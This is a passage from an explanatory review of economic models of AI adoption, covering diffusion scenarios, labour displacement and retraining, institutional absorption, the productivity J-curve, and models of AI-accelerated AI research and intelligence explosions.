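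Wages in the model also adjust slowly. Each year, pay in cognitive occupations closes half the gap between its current level and the level at which firms would want to employ everyone. In the extreme scenario, this leaves 17.9 percent of cognitive workers unemployed and those still employed earning 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. With fully flexible wages, unemployment in the group would be 2.6 percent, but pay would be 42.2 percent lower. With very rigid wages, unemployment would reach 24 percent and pay would be 2.8 percent higher. The researchers found no agreed estimate of how rigid wages are, so the model is more informative about the total harm to cognitive workers than about how it would be split between unemployment and lower pay.

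These obstacles limit how fast workers can move but don't affect how fast AI spreads. In the extreme scenario, the diffusion share keeps rising along its curve while almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work. Governments might well intervene before then, and firms might invest less if their customers were losing their incomes. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out politics, business cycles and the effect of job losses on demand. The model also understates one difficulty of changing occupations, since a displaced manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage.

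### Why research adds little by 2030

In this model, AI adds little to output by speeding up the discovery of new ideas, although many forecasters expect this to be its most important effect. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on research. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger, research spending also rises by 5 percent, which speeds up the growth of ideas by at most 5 percent. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year would then become at most 1.05 percent.

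The effect is small because new ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out, and because the benefits take decades to build up. In the extreme scenario, research spending is about a third higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI. If spending stayed at that level, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but by 2030 it is only 0.6 percent larger.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that new ideas don't make AI more capable or expand the range of tasks it can perform. They only make people more productive in everything they do. Any acceleration from AI improving AI has to be included in the assumed values of m and a, so the researchers regard their estimate as a likely lower bound. Other economists have built models in which automated research feeds back into automation, and some of those produce explosive growth.

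### A survey of the public

To compare their scenarios with what people expect, Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. It asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Other questions covered how widely people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

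The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. The researchers converted the answers into values of the model's parameters:

| Parameter | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Affected mass, m | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Diffusion share, d | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Gain, a | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
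| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 |

They then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions about 2030. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, the increase ranged from 3 to 19 percent. Nobody in the survey forecast GDP, so these figures are calculated by the model from their answers. For parameters the survey didn't cover, such as how easily the economy can add capital, they used the values from the substantial scenario.

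The figure for m is the least reliable. The researchers assumed that an AI able to do six of the eight tasks could do 71 percent of cognitive work. But when they asked people in cognitive occupations about their own jobs, the median answer was that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their working hours. That answer would lower m from 0.44 to about 0.17, below its value in the modest scenario. With the other median answers unchanged, the productivity gain from the formula would fall from 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. People may underestimate how much of their own work AI could do, or they may know about parts of their work that the list of eight tasks leaves out.

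### Does the model separate capability from use?

The measure of what AI can do (m) and the measure of how much people use it (d) are less distinct in practice than on paper.

The starting value of m, 0.14, comes from data on use. It is an average of "observed exposure", which scores an occupation by how much of its working time goes to tasks for which people already use Claude significantly at work. Tasks where Claude only assists a worker count half, and tasks that Claude could do well but that hardly anyone gives it count as zero. Korinek and colleagues call this starting value conservative. However, they take their 2030 values from the range of expert ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the rise from 0.14 to 0.30 in the substantial scenario may therefore come from a change in what m measures rather than from improvement in AI.

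Suppose that AI's technical reach was already 30 percent of tasks in mid-2026. If people were using AI for 1.4 percent of all work, as the researchers estimate, the diffusion share would have been under 5 percent instead of 10 percent. It would then have to rise as steeply as in the extreme scenario to reach 40 percent by 2030. The endpoint would be the same, but reaching it would depend entirely on firms and workers changing their habits, with no increase in AI's technical reach needed.

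Output data can't show which description is right, because the model always multiplies m by d. An AI that can do 60 percent of tasks and is used for a fifth of those tasks has the same effect on output as one that can do 30 percent and is used for two-fifths. The difference matters to a government because it could achieve a great deal by helping firms adopt existing AI in the first case, but would sooner run into the limits of the technology in the second.

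The two curves also have no influence on each other. Here, m could double without changing d, whereas in the threshold model of adoption, better AI brings in more users. The gain per use doesn't depend on adoption either. If AI spreads first to the firms and tasks with the most to gain, the average gain should fall as it reaches less promising uses, unless the technology improves fast enough to compensate. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, the average gain rises steadily.

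Because the researchers set the inputs by hand, the choice of scenarios matters a great deal. All three inputs are low in the modest scenario and high in the extreme one. None of the scenarios represents the view that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely if AI keeps improving quickly, in which capability races ahead and use lags far behind. The formula can show roughly what that would look like. With m and a from the extreme scenario and d from the modest one, the productivity gain is

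0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.048

or about 5 percent. That is closer to the substantial scenario than to the extreme one, despite the most capable AI in the paper. An online tool published with the paper lets anyone try such combinations.

Korinek and colleagues present the three scenarios as a way to compare assumptions and don't assign them probabilities. They write that the data can't yet rule out any of the three. No data could do so yet, because all three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027, though a reader could interpolate the curves to get earlier figures to check. The scenarios stop at 2030 largely because the model covers only cognitive work, and robots might by then be changing physical work too.

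### One falling cost

Another approach is to derive the spread of AI from its cost. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença (2026) asks how far poorer countries would fall behind if AI made rich economies grow much faster. He applies the threshold model to tasks instead of firms, so each task is automated as soon as a machine can do it for less than a person. As machines get cheaper for a given quality of work, firms automate easy tasks before harder ones, and the automated share of tasks can again follow a logistic curve.

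The same falling cost also produces a fixed delay between countries. Suppose the cost of using machines halves every three years. In a rich country, a machine can do a task for $80 and a worker can do it for $10. The machine has to become eight times cheaper, which takes three halvings, or nine years. In a poorer country, expensive credit and unreliable electricity raise the machine's cost to $160, while the worker costs $2. There the machine has to become 80 times cheaper, which takes 19 years. The poorer country automates the task ten years later.

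For a task four times as hard to automate, both countries would wait another six years, and the delay between them would still be ten. In general,

delay = (halving time of machine costs) × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where the cost disadvantage is the ratio of machine to labour costs in the poorer country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. In the example it is 80 divided by 8, or 10.

Latham-Proença links automation to growth by treating people as a bottleneck. As long as some necessary tasks need human workers, adding machines brings smaller and smaller returns. Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, output grows as fast as firms can reinvest it. He assumes that growth rises from 2 percent a year towards 18 percent as automation proceeds, taking the 18 percent rate for a fully automated economy from an earlier paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Growth would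 be 7.7 percent halfway to full automation and 12.1 percent three-quarters of the way.

In his central case, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and poorer ones follow ten years behind. A poorer country misses ten years of an extra 16 percentage points of growth, so after 25 years its income would have been e^(0.16 × 10), or almost 5, times as high with no delay. If automation stopped halfway, the same calculation would give about 1.8 times. The delay stays at ten years, but the income gap widens because faster growth makes each year of delay a larger loss of income.

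Latham-Proença says his central figure is too fragile to bet on literally. He sets the 15-year transition and the ten-year delay directly instead of estimating how fast machine costs fall and how task difficulty is distributed, because he thinks neither can be measured well enough. The delay has some historical support from a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that the internet and personal computers reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. He adds a few years because poorer countries have also used new technologies less intensively once they arrived.

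In the model, the length of the transition and the delay both depend on how fast machine costs fall. If costs fell three times as fast, the transition would take five years instead of 15, the delay would shrink from ten years to about three and a third, and the final income ratio would be 1.7 instead of 5. The calculator that accompanies the note weakens this link because it lets users shorten the transition and leave the delay at ten years. Latham-Proença points out that a fast transition with a long delay fits poorly with the theory. It could still happen if tasks were more alike in difficulty than he assumes, since that would shorten the transition without affecting the delay.

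His model includes the link between capability and use that Korinek and colleagues leave out, because a better or cheaper machine automatically leads to more automation. But its only measure of progress is the share of tasks that machines actually perform, so it can't represent an AI that is good enough and cheap enough to use but that nobody uses.

Most institutional obstacles enter the model as an extra cost of using machines, which falling prices soon offset. The cost of using AI halves every three years, so if a country's rules and habits doubled it, they would delay automation by three years. Even if they multiplied it by a thousand, the delay would be about 30 years. Treating an obstacle as an extra cost is plausible for expensive credit or a shortage of engineers. It's much less plausible for a licensing law that requires a doctor's signature, because a hospital must obey the law however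 cheap the machine becomes. Latham-Proença can represent such a law only by lowering the share of tasks that machines ever take over, so the model can't show how long a country might take to change it.

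## How do models represent the limits on what institutions can absorb?

A modeller can limit how fast institutions change, instead of treating institutional obstacles as an extra cost of using AI. The limit can rise as institutions fall further behind, or it can stay fixed. After ten years of rapid progress in AI, the results of these two versions can differ more than a hundredfold.

### Two rules for catching up

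Let C be capability, measured on a scale with no upper end, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Let B be absorbed capability, the level that institutions have actually put to use. Under proportional absorption, the speed of change is proportional to the gap, as it was for the cup of tea:

dB/dt = (C − B) / τ

The room's temperature stayed fixed, whereas capability keeps moving. Suppose that C grows exponentially at rate g. Wherever B starts, it settles at a constant fraction f of C. Substituting B = fC gives fgC on the left side and (1 − f)C/τ on the right, so

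f = 1 / (1 + gτ)

If capability doubles every year, its growth rate g is 0.69. With a time constant τ of five years, the fraction of capability that institutions use, f, is 1/4.47, or about 22 percent. The capability they use, B, then doubles every year too, so institutions stay a constant time behind. That delay is ln(1 + gτ)/g, or about 2.2 years here. Faster progress lowers f but also shortens the delay. If capability doubled every six months, institutions would use only 13 percent of it and be about a year and a half behind.

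Under capacity-limited absorption, institutions carry through the same amount of change each year, however far behind they are:

dB/dt = A, as long as B is below C

Here A is absorption capacity. The table compares two institutions, assuming capability is 1 today and doubles every year. Both have absorbed 0.22 so far and are now adding 0.155 a year.

| Years from now | Capability | Absorbed under the proportional rule | Absorbed at a fixed rate |
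|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.22 (2.2 years behind) | 0.22 (2.2 years behind) |
| 5 | 32 | 7.2 (2.2 years behind) | 1.0 (5 years behind) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 229 (2.2 years behind) | 1.8 (9.2 years behind) |

When an institution absorbs at a fixed rate, the gap widens without limit. Changing the parameters matters much less than changing the rule. Raising the time constant from five years to twenty would lower the absorbed share from 22 to 7 percent and lengthen the delay to 3.9 years, but B would still double every year. An institution with ten times the fixed capacity would be six years behind after a decade instead of nine, but the gap would still be growing.

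The proportional rule is more realistic when a bigger step takes no more work than a smaller one. Suppose one clinic in five, chosen at random, replaces its transcription software each year, always with the best version available. The average clinic then follows the proportional rule with a time constant of five years, because skipping three generations of software takes no more effort than skipping one. A hospital that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures for every new use of AI is closer to the fixed rate.

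The same terms can describe the dispute over whether AI will remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Suppose that capable AI helps with the retraining and the paperwork, so that the limit A rises in proportion to capability, as cC. If c is smaller than g, absorbed capability settles at the fraction c/g of C, and institutions keep pace much as they do under the proportional rule. A hard limit on the speed of change therefore produces an ever-growing gap only if the limit grows more slowly than capability.

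### When capability has a ceiling

A gap can't widen forever if capability stops rising. Technical reach, for example, is a share of work tasks, so it can't exceed 100 percent.

Suppose that AI becomes able to do 60 percent of tasks and improves no further. Two economies start from zero and begin by absorbing 3 percentage points a year. The one with a fixed rate finishes after 20 years. The one that follows the proportional rule slows down as its gap shrinks, so it has absorbed only 38 points after 20 years and needs 60 years to reach 57. The fixed rate did very badly when capability grew exponentially, but here it is faster. How long the transition takes depends as much on the size of A or τ as on the rule.

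A modeller can also combine the rules by letting institutions absorb in proportion to the gap, up to a maximum rate. While the gap is small, these institutions behave as they would under the proportional rule alone, so a period of easy adoption provides little evidence of where the maximum lies.

### Capacity as a multiplier

Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, uses the proportional rule for countries that import AI instead of developing it. In the letters used above, his equation is

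dB/dt = rT(C − B)

Tritsaris offers, as a possible extension, an equation in which AI's usefulness for research in an importing country, B, rises at a rate of rT(C − B). C is how useful the world's best AI is for research, r is the constant speed of diffusion, and T can represent openness to trade, foreign investment or the country's absorptive capacity. The time constant is 1/(rT), so a country with half the capacity takes twice as long to close the same share of its gap. Because capacity multiplies the gap and doesn't cap the speed, even a country with poor capacity eventually grows as fast as the frontier. Tritsaris doesn't simulate the equation.

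In the model that Tritsaris does simulate, institutional friction affects how far automation goes. Each task an economy automates makes it harder to change course later, and he counts this lock-in as a cost. With his baseline values, automating one more task costs four times as much when 60 percent of tasks are already automated as when 30 percent are. The economy stops automating tasks when that cost equals the gain.

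He adds a similar brake on research, because someone has to review papers, build prototypes and satisfy regulators. Checking costs rise faster than the flow of new ideas, so the stock of knowledge levels off. With his baseline values and a fixed level of automation, doubling AI's usefulness in research raises the final stock by only about 20 percent. Both brakes set an upper limit, so they represent permanent obstacles better than ones that take time to clear.

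### A queue for retraining

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, asks whether faster automation does more harm when the total amount of automation stays the same. In his main example, AI eventually takes over the routine jobs that employ 35 percent of working-age people. The fraction of this automation that has already happened, a, follows a logistic curve with steepness κ. The share of the population that loses its jobs each year is therefore

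Φ = 0.35 × κa(1 − a)

Doubling κ doubles the peak of Φ but leaves the total at 35 percent.

Displaced workers join a pool, R, of people who are retraining and looking for work. They leave it at a rate ρ for non-routine jobs, L, or at a rate μ for permanent inactivity, X. With some of the letters changed, the equations are

dR/dt = Φ − (ρ + μ)R

dL/dt = ρR

dX/dt = μR

The rate at which people give up depends on congestion and pay:

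μ = 0.02 + 0.12q − 0.15w, or zero if that is negative

Congestion, q, is Φ/(ρR), the number of people who join the pool for each one who finds a new job. Pay in non-routine jobs, w, starts at 1 and falls as retrained workers compete for those jobs:

w = (0.65 / L)^(1/1.5)

Faster automation can therefore discourage people both by crowding the retraining system and by lowering the wage that they are retraining for.

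Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 0.20 a year, the bottom of a range of 0.2 to 0.5 based on job-finding rates, spending on training and employment law. For κ, curves fitted to surveys of AI adoption give him a range of 0.3 to 0.6. His main comparison uses speeds well outside that range, which exaggerates the contrast:

| | Slow (κ = 0.15) | Fast (κ = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for automation to go from 10 to 90 percent complete | 29 years | 4.4 years |
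| Peak job losses per year, share of working-age people | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Working-age people in the labour force at the end | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Final pay in non-routine jobs, compared with the start | −20% | −15% |

About a fifth of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently under slow adoption, and more than two-fifths do under fast adoption. Wages end up higher under fast adoption because fewer people compete for the jobs, so wages alone are a misleading measure of how well the transition went. Cumulative labour income is also misleading for a long time, because it is higher under fast adoption for the first 76 years.

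Levy Yeyati describes the retraining system as having finite capacity, but the equations contain no maximum. The number of people who find new jobs each year is ρR, so if the pool R doubles, that number doubles too. This is the proportional rule, with a time constant of five years when nobody gives up. If training centres could handle only 2 percent of the population a year, retraining everyone who lost a job would take at least 17 years, no matter how quickly the jobs disappeared.

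Oddly, a longer queue makes people in the model more hopeful, because the model assumes that a bigger pool produces more graduates, which lowers the congestion measure q. Suppose that 4 percent of the population loses its jobs this year, 10 percent is already in the pool and pay hasn't yet changed. Then q is 2, μ is 0.11, and people give up at a rate of 1.1 percent of the population a year. If 20 percent were in the pool instead, q would fall to 1 and nobody would give up. In a follow-up, *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati notes that q measures how heavily people are using the system and can fall while unemployment stays high. That is accurate, but it doesn't make q a good measure of how long an unemployed person expects to wait.

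The model also produces a best speed of adoption, 0.36, at which 10.7 percent of the population leaves the labour force for good. Levy Yeyati compares this with an "illustrative" market speed of 0.90 and argues that firms adopt too fast because they don't pay for the congestion they cause. However, 0.90 is 50 percent above the top of his own survey-based range, and at the bottom of that range firms would adopt slightly too slowly. The best speed also depends on his assumption that a year of permanent inactivity costs society five times as much as a year of unemployment.

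His conclusion about policy is less sensitive to these numbers. When more of the people in the pool find work each year, society can absorb faster automation, so retraining complements rapid adoption. *Too Old to Adjust* makes a similar point about age. In its model, older workers complete retraining at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and are more likely to give up. The best speed of automation is about 0.35 when three-quarters of the displaced workers are young, and 0.24 when about a third are.

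In both papers, the shortage of retraining never slows the spread of AI. Adoption follows a preset curve whatever happens to the workers, as it does in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Levy Yeyati's equations therefore describe the harm from exceeding society's capacity to absorb AI, but they can't show whether limits on that capacity would slow adoption.

### Laws that arrive late

Taeyoon Kim applies a similar approach to law in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*. Kim's Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model has two logistic curves, one for technology and one for legal coverage. Kim defines the burden on society as the area between the curves while technology is ahead.

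Kim measures time from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union's AI Act entered into force 1.67 years later, which he takes as the date when legal coverage reached 10 percent. The Act was due to apply generally two years after that, when he assumes coverage reaches 90 percent. The midpoint of the legal curve is therefore at 1.67 + 2/2 = 2.67 years. Kim puts the midpoint of the technology curve at one year and derives its steepness from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI doubles every six months.

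Kim then finds that starting the law a year earlier cuts the burden by 64.2 percent, while completing the rollout in one year instead of two cuts it by 30.3 percent. He concludes that governments should act early, even with imperfect rules, and use provisional guidelines if necessary.

The two-to-one advantage follows almost entirely from how he defines the midpoint. An earlier start makes the whole legal curve a year earlier, but a shorter rollout makes its midpoint only half a year earlier. The area between two S-curves that both rise from 0 to 1 is roughly the distance between their midpoints, here 1.67 years. Dividing 1 and 0.5 by 1.67 gives 60 and 30 percent, close to the simulated results. The simulation therefore adds little evidence that early laws work better. It also leaves out the main argument for waiting, that legislators who act before they understand a technology may write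 the wrong law.

Kim's assumption of almost no friction between capability and society has a larger effect. If the friction coefficient, which multiplies the technology curve, were 0.5 instead of about 1, the burden would be about two-thirds smaller. But that coefficient lowers the curve's ceiling without delaying the curve, so it represents a society that never makes full use of AI. Slow adoption would instead shift the curve to the right. If society's use of AI ran one year behind capability, the burden would be 57 percent smaller, nearly as large a reduction as Kim gets from passing the law a year earlier.

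The technology curve also quickly nears its ceiling. With Kim's parameters, it passes 98 percent of that ceiling by November 2026, after which there is almost nothing new for the law to cover. The law is certain to catch up in such a model, but it might never do so if capability kept growing and legislators could handle only so many bills a year.

### Firms that dip before they gain

Firms absorb a technology by spending money and staff time on reorganisation, much of which their accounts don't record as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show how this can make productivity appear to fall and later rise, in a J shape. Their argument applies to general purpose technologies, such as electricity and AI, which are useful across the economy but require new processes and skills.

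Suppose that 100 employees produce $10 million of output a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the company's procedures around AI instead of doing their usual work. Recorded output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The company has also produced new procedures worth $1 million, but these don't appear in its accounts. The next year all 100 employees do their usual work, and the new procedures raise output to $10.2 million, so measured productivity is 2 percent higher than at the start. But the extra $200,000 is the return on a $1 million investment, just as if the company had bought a machine. If statisticians counted that investment, they would find no fall in productivity in the first year and a smaller rise in the second.

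Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to American data on computer hardware and software. They calculated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. In an earlier version of the paper (2018), they put the difference at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004, so official statistics understated productivity growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Decades after firms began to buy computers, the economy as a whole had not reached the later phase, in which official statistics should overstate productivity growth. In the 2018 version, the three economists found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

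The strongest evidence on AI itself comes from American factories, though it points to a somewhat different explanation. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined two Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021 with performance records for tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33 percent less productive in the short run. Among plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, the estimated productivity loss was about 44 percent. The researchers warn against applying that figure to digitally advanced firms, which were better prepared.

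These losses seem to be mostly real. Factories that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss occurred because managers abandoned practices that had worked well, such as lean manufacturing. An accounting correction like the one Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson propose would not remove such losses.

Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. This fits the rising part of the J, but McElheran and colleagues don't know the year in which each plant adopted AI, so they can't say when losses turned into gains. Most of their data also predate generative AI. The dip may be smaller for recent tools, because an office that buys a chatbot subscription has to change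 less than a factory that installs a system to inspect its products. McElheran and colleagues note that others have found productivity gains in narrower uses of AI, such as customer support and software development.

The evidence for large companies is mixed. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares profit margins from 2016 to 2025 among firms at different levels of AI adoption. Outside the technology sector, margins were lower at early levels of adoption and higher at advanced ones, as the J-curve predicts. Technology firms showed no clear dip, and those at the highest level of adoption had margins about 5 percentage points above those of firms that hardly used AI. But profit margins can change for reasons unrelated to productivity, and the paper acknowledges that the firms with the most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively.

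*The Innovation Tax* (2026) claims to find a J-curve in American banks, but its evidence is weaker. It dates adoption to the first quarter in which a bank mentioned generative AI in its filings to the financial regulator. Compared with other banks, the adopters' return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the quarter before that mention and 0.3 points higher in the quarter of the mention. The paper attributes the earlier decline to the cost of preparing for AI. But a bank is unlikely to benefit from reorganising in the same quarter that it first mentions the technology. Managers may be more willing to talk about AI when results are good.

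Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing firms on a characteristic that the firms didn't choose in response to AI. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes to use workforce data from before generative AI became available to measure how much of each firm's work it could do. Firms where AI could do more of the work are more likely to adopt it and also use it more intensively, so the design includes survey data on adoption to separate the two effects.

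## What happens when adoption speeds up AI progress?

In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI improves on a preset schedule regardless of how many people use it, and new ideas don't make AI more capable. The template's capability equation, dC/dt = f(C, D), includes two effects that those scenarios leave out. Use across society, D, earns money that developers can spend on computing power. Capability, C, can also speed up its own growth if developers use AI to do AI research. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms holds back the first effect much more than the second.

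### Customers and researchers

In the revenue loop, customers fund AI progress. A law firm pays for a system that reviews leases, and the developer spends the money on chips to train a better system that more firms want to buy. Customers' use can also teach developers how to improve their products. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies with both effects. In some of his simulations, the leading economy keeps pulling further ahead even though AI does not speed up AI research. In others, imitation or slow investment erodes the lead. He assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and that organisations can deploy it reliably, so using AI may produce gains more easily in his model than in practice.

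The research loop operates within the AI developer's own research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems enlarge that workforce as they get better and faster at research, and how the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Earlier technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better design tools, which help produce better chips.

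A developer can use a new model to help build the next one as soon as training ends, but the model may bring in little extra revenue until customers have retrained their staff and rewritten their procedures. Investors can fund the developer in the meantime. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though some companies, such as Anthropic, are well off that trend. They also report that investors finance most of developers' spending, based on their expectations. As long as investors remain optimistic, developers can keep buying chips at the same pace even if customers are slow to adopt the models.

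### When growth speeds up by itself

Research tends to get harder as a field advances. Suppose that the research input needed to keep capability growing at a given percentage rate rises in proportion to C^b. If b is 1, developers need twice the input each time capability doubles. Suppose also that AI does part of the research, so that the input available rises as C^x. Then

growth rate of C = k × C^x / C^b = k × C^(x − b)

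where k is a constant. Growth speeds up as capability rises if x is greater than b, and slows down if x is smaller. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and developers add no human researchers or computing power.

| x − b | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 4 years | 75 years |
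| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that capability becomes infinite after 41 months, which mathematicians call a singularity. In practice, some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then.

A loop too weak for acceleration can still make progress much faster. Suppose that developers keep buying more chips and hiring more people, and that these purchased inputs grow at a steady rate n. Capability then settles at a growth rate where the extra inputs just offset the rising difficulty of research:

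growth rate of C = n / (b − x)

With b at 1, capability grows at rate n if AI gives no help with research, at 2n if x is 0.5, and at 5n if x is 0.8. Because growth is a multiple of n in each case, if slow adoption halved the growth of purchased inputs, it would eventually halve the growth of capability too. This limit no longer holds only when x exceeds b, because capability can then accelerate even if n is zero.

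Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition for the two loops together. Grouping their terms gives

P + εQ > 1

P is the strength of the research loop, which equals x divided by b. ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which output, or a developer's revenue, rises when capability rises by 1 percent. Q measures how strongly the chips and data bought with that money raise capability. Slow adoption can lower ε but doesn't affect P. If P were 0.6 and Q were 0.8, for example, ε would have to exceed 0.5 for progress to accelerate. If P were 1.1, progress would accelerate even without customers.

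How much slow adoption lowers ε depends on how institutions absorb AI. Under proportional absorption, use eventually grows as fast as capability, so developers still get the revenue, but later. In the earlier fixed-rate example, use at first grows by about 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in capability, but after ten years by only about 0.13 percent, so if revenue follows use, the revenue loop gradually dies out.

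### Models with a loop

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, presented an early formal model, built around computing power, of how AI progress might accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues count it among the foundations of the economics of AI that improves AI, along with a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on automation and explosive growth.

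Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, connects computing power to the whole economy. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of tasks, and society can run more AI workers on each. Output rises, and society spends part of the increase on more chips and on research into better hardware and software. Software efficiency, S, follows the equation

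(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on software research and θ sets how productive that spending is. The exponent φ plays the part of b, and λ determines how much faster progress becomes when spending rises. Hardware has an equation of the same form. Better hardware helps only the chips that society buys afterwards, whereas better software makes every existing chip more useful.

Spending is the only research input in these equations. If a developer replaced its researchers with AI but spent the same amount, software wouldn't improve any faster unless the modeller also changed θ. GATE therefore mainly represents the revenue loop. In the model, effective compute used to serve customers isn't available for training.

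Delays in GATE come mostly from building chips and other capital, because each addition costs more the faster society expands the stock. The model doesn't separately track firms that could profitably use AI but haven't yet reorganised. Displaced workers either move smoothly to other tasks or leave the labour force for good, depending on the case the user selects. An imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise the present value of people's consumption. In the basic version she knows the future, so she can pay for chips long before the benefits arrive, as optimistic investors do. Optional settings make her uncertain about AI or have her undervalue research, both of which reduce investment. Epoch AI published the model as an online tool for comparing scenarios.

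Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give AI a direct role in research. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), sets out the core of their approach for AI that can do research as well as people can. Let K be the computing power used for research. The amount of AI labour, L, is then KS, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. With some of the letters changed, the equation for progress is

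dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. Substituting KS for L and dividing by S gives

(dS/dt) / S = δ × K^λ × S^(λ − β)

This is the earlier condition, with λ in place of x and β in place of b. If AI researchers partly duplicate each other's work, λ is less than 1. Efficiency then accelerates only if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly enough.

The full model has several research sectors, and progress in one can raise the productivity of research in others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. The 5 percent figure represents slow adoption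 outside software research, so the result supports the view that AI progress could accelerate while most of society has barely changed. It doesn't show how soon developers could fully automate software research, which might be the hardest step.

Counting AI researchers by software efficiency can also make the loop look too strong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the benchmark model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research that each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Greater efficiency adds more researchers of the same ability, which may not help if none of them can choose a promising experiment.

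Economists tend to have more confidence in the loops that depend on factories and customers. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* concludes that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50 percent chance that better software could sustain accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology and about 80 percent for greater chip production. These figures are judgements rather than statistical estimates. The software loop is the most doubtful of the three, but it can act soonest because it doesn't require new chip factories.

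### The time each round takes

Equations like these treat progress as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. They design a model, train it, test it and only then use it to help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any particular date. In the bottom row of the doubling table, the tenth doubling takes about 16 days. A developer that needs three months to train and test a model could not use each doubling to help produce the next that quickly. Capability could still grow faster than exponentially if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

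A singularity occurs only if rounds get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

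Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could shrink this far. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades to design, while better training methods take months. Developers can change the software around a model within seconds, but that affects only a small part of its ability. He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would be the steep part of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up while automation shortens the rounds, settles at a faster exponential rate, and then levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

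AI progress could overwhelm institutions even if it sped up only once and then held a constant pace. If AI made research ten times as fast, developers would achieve in one year what would have taken a decade at the old pace.

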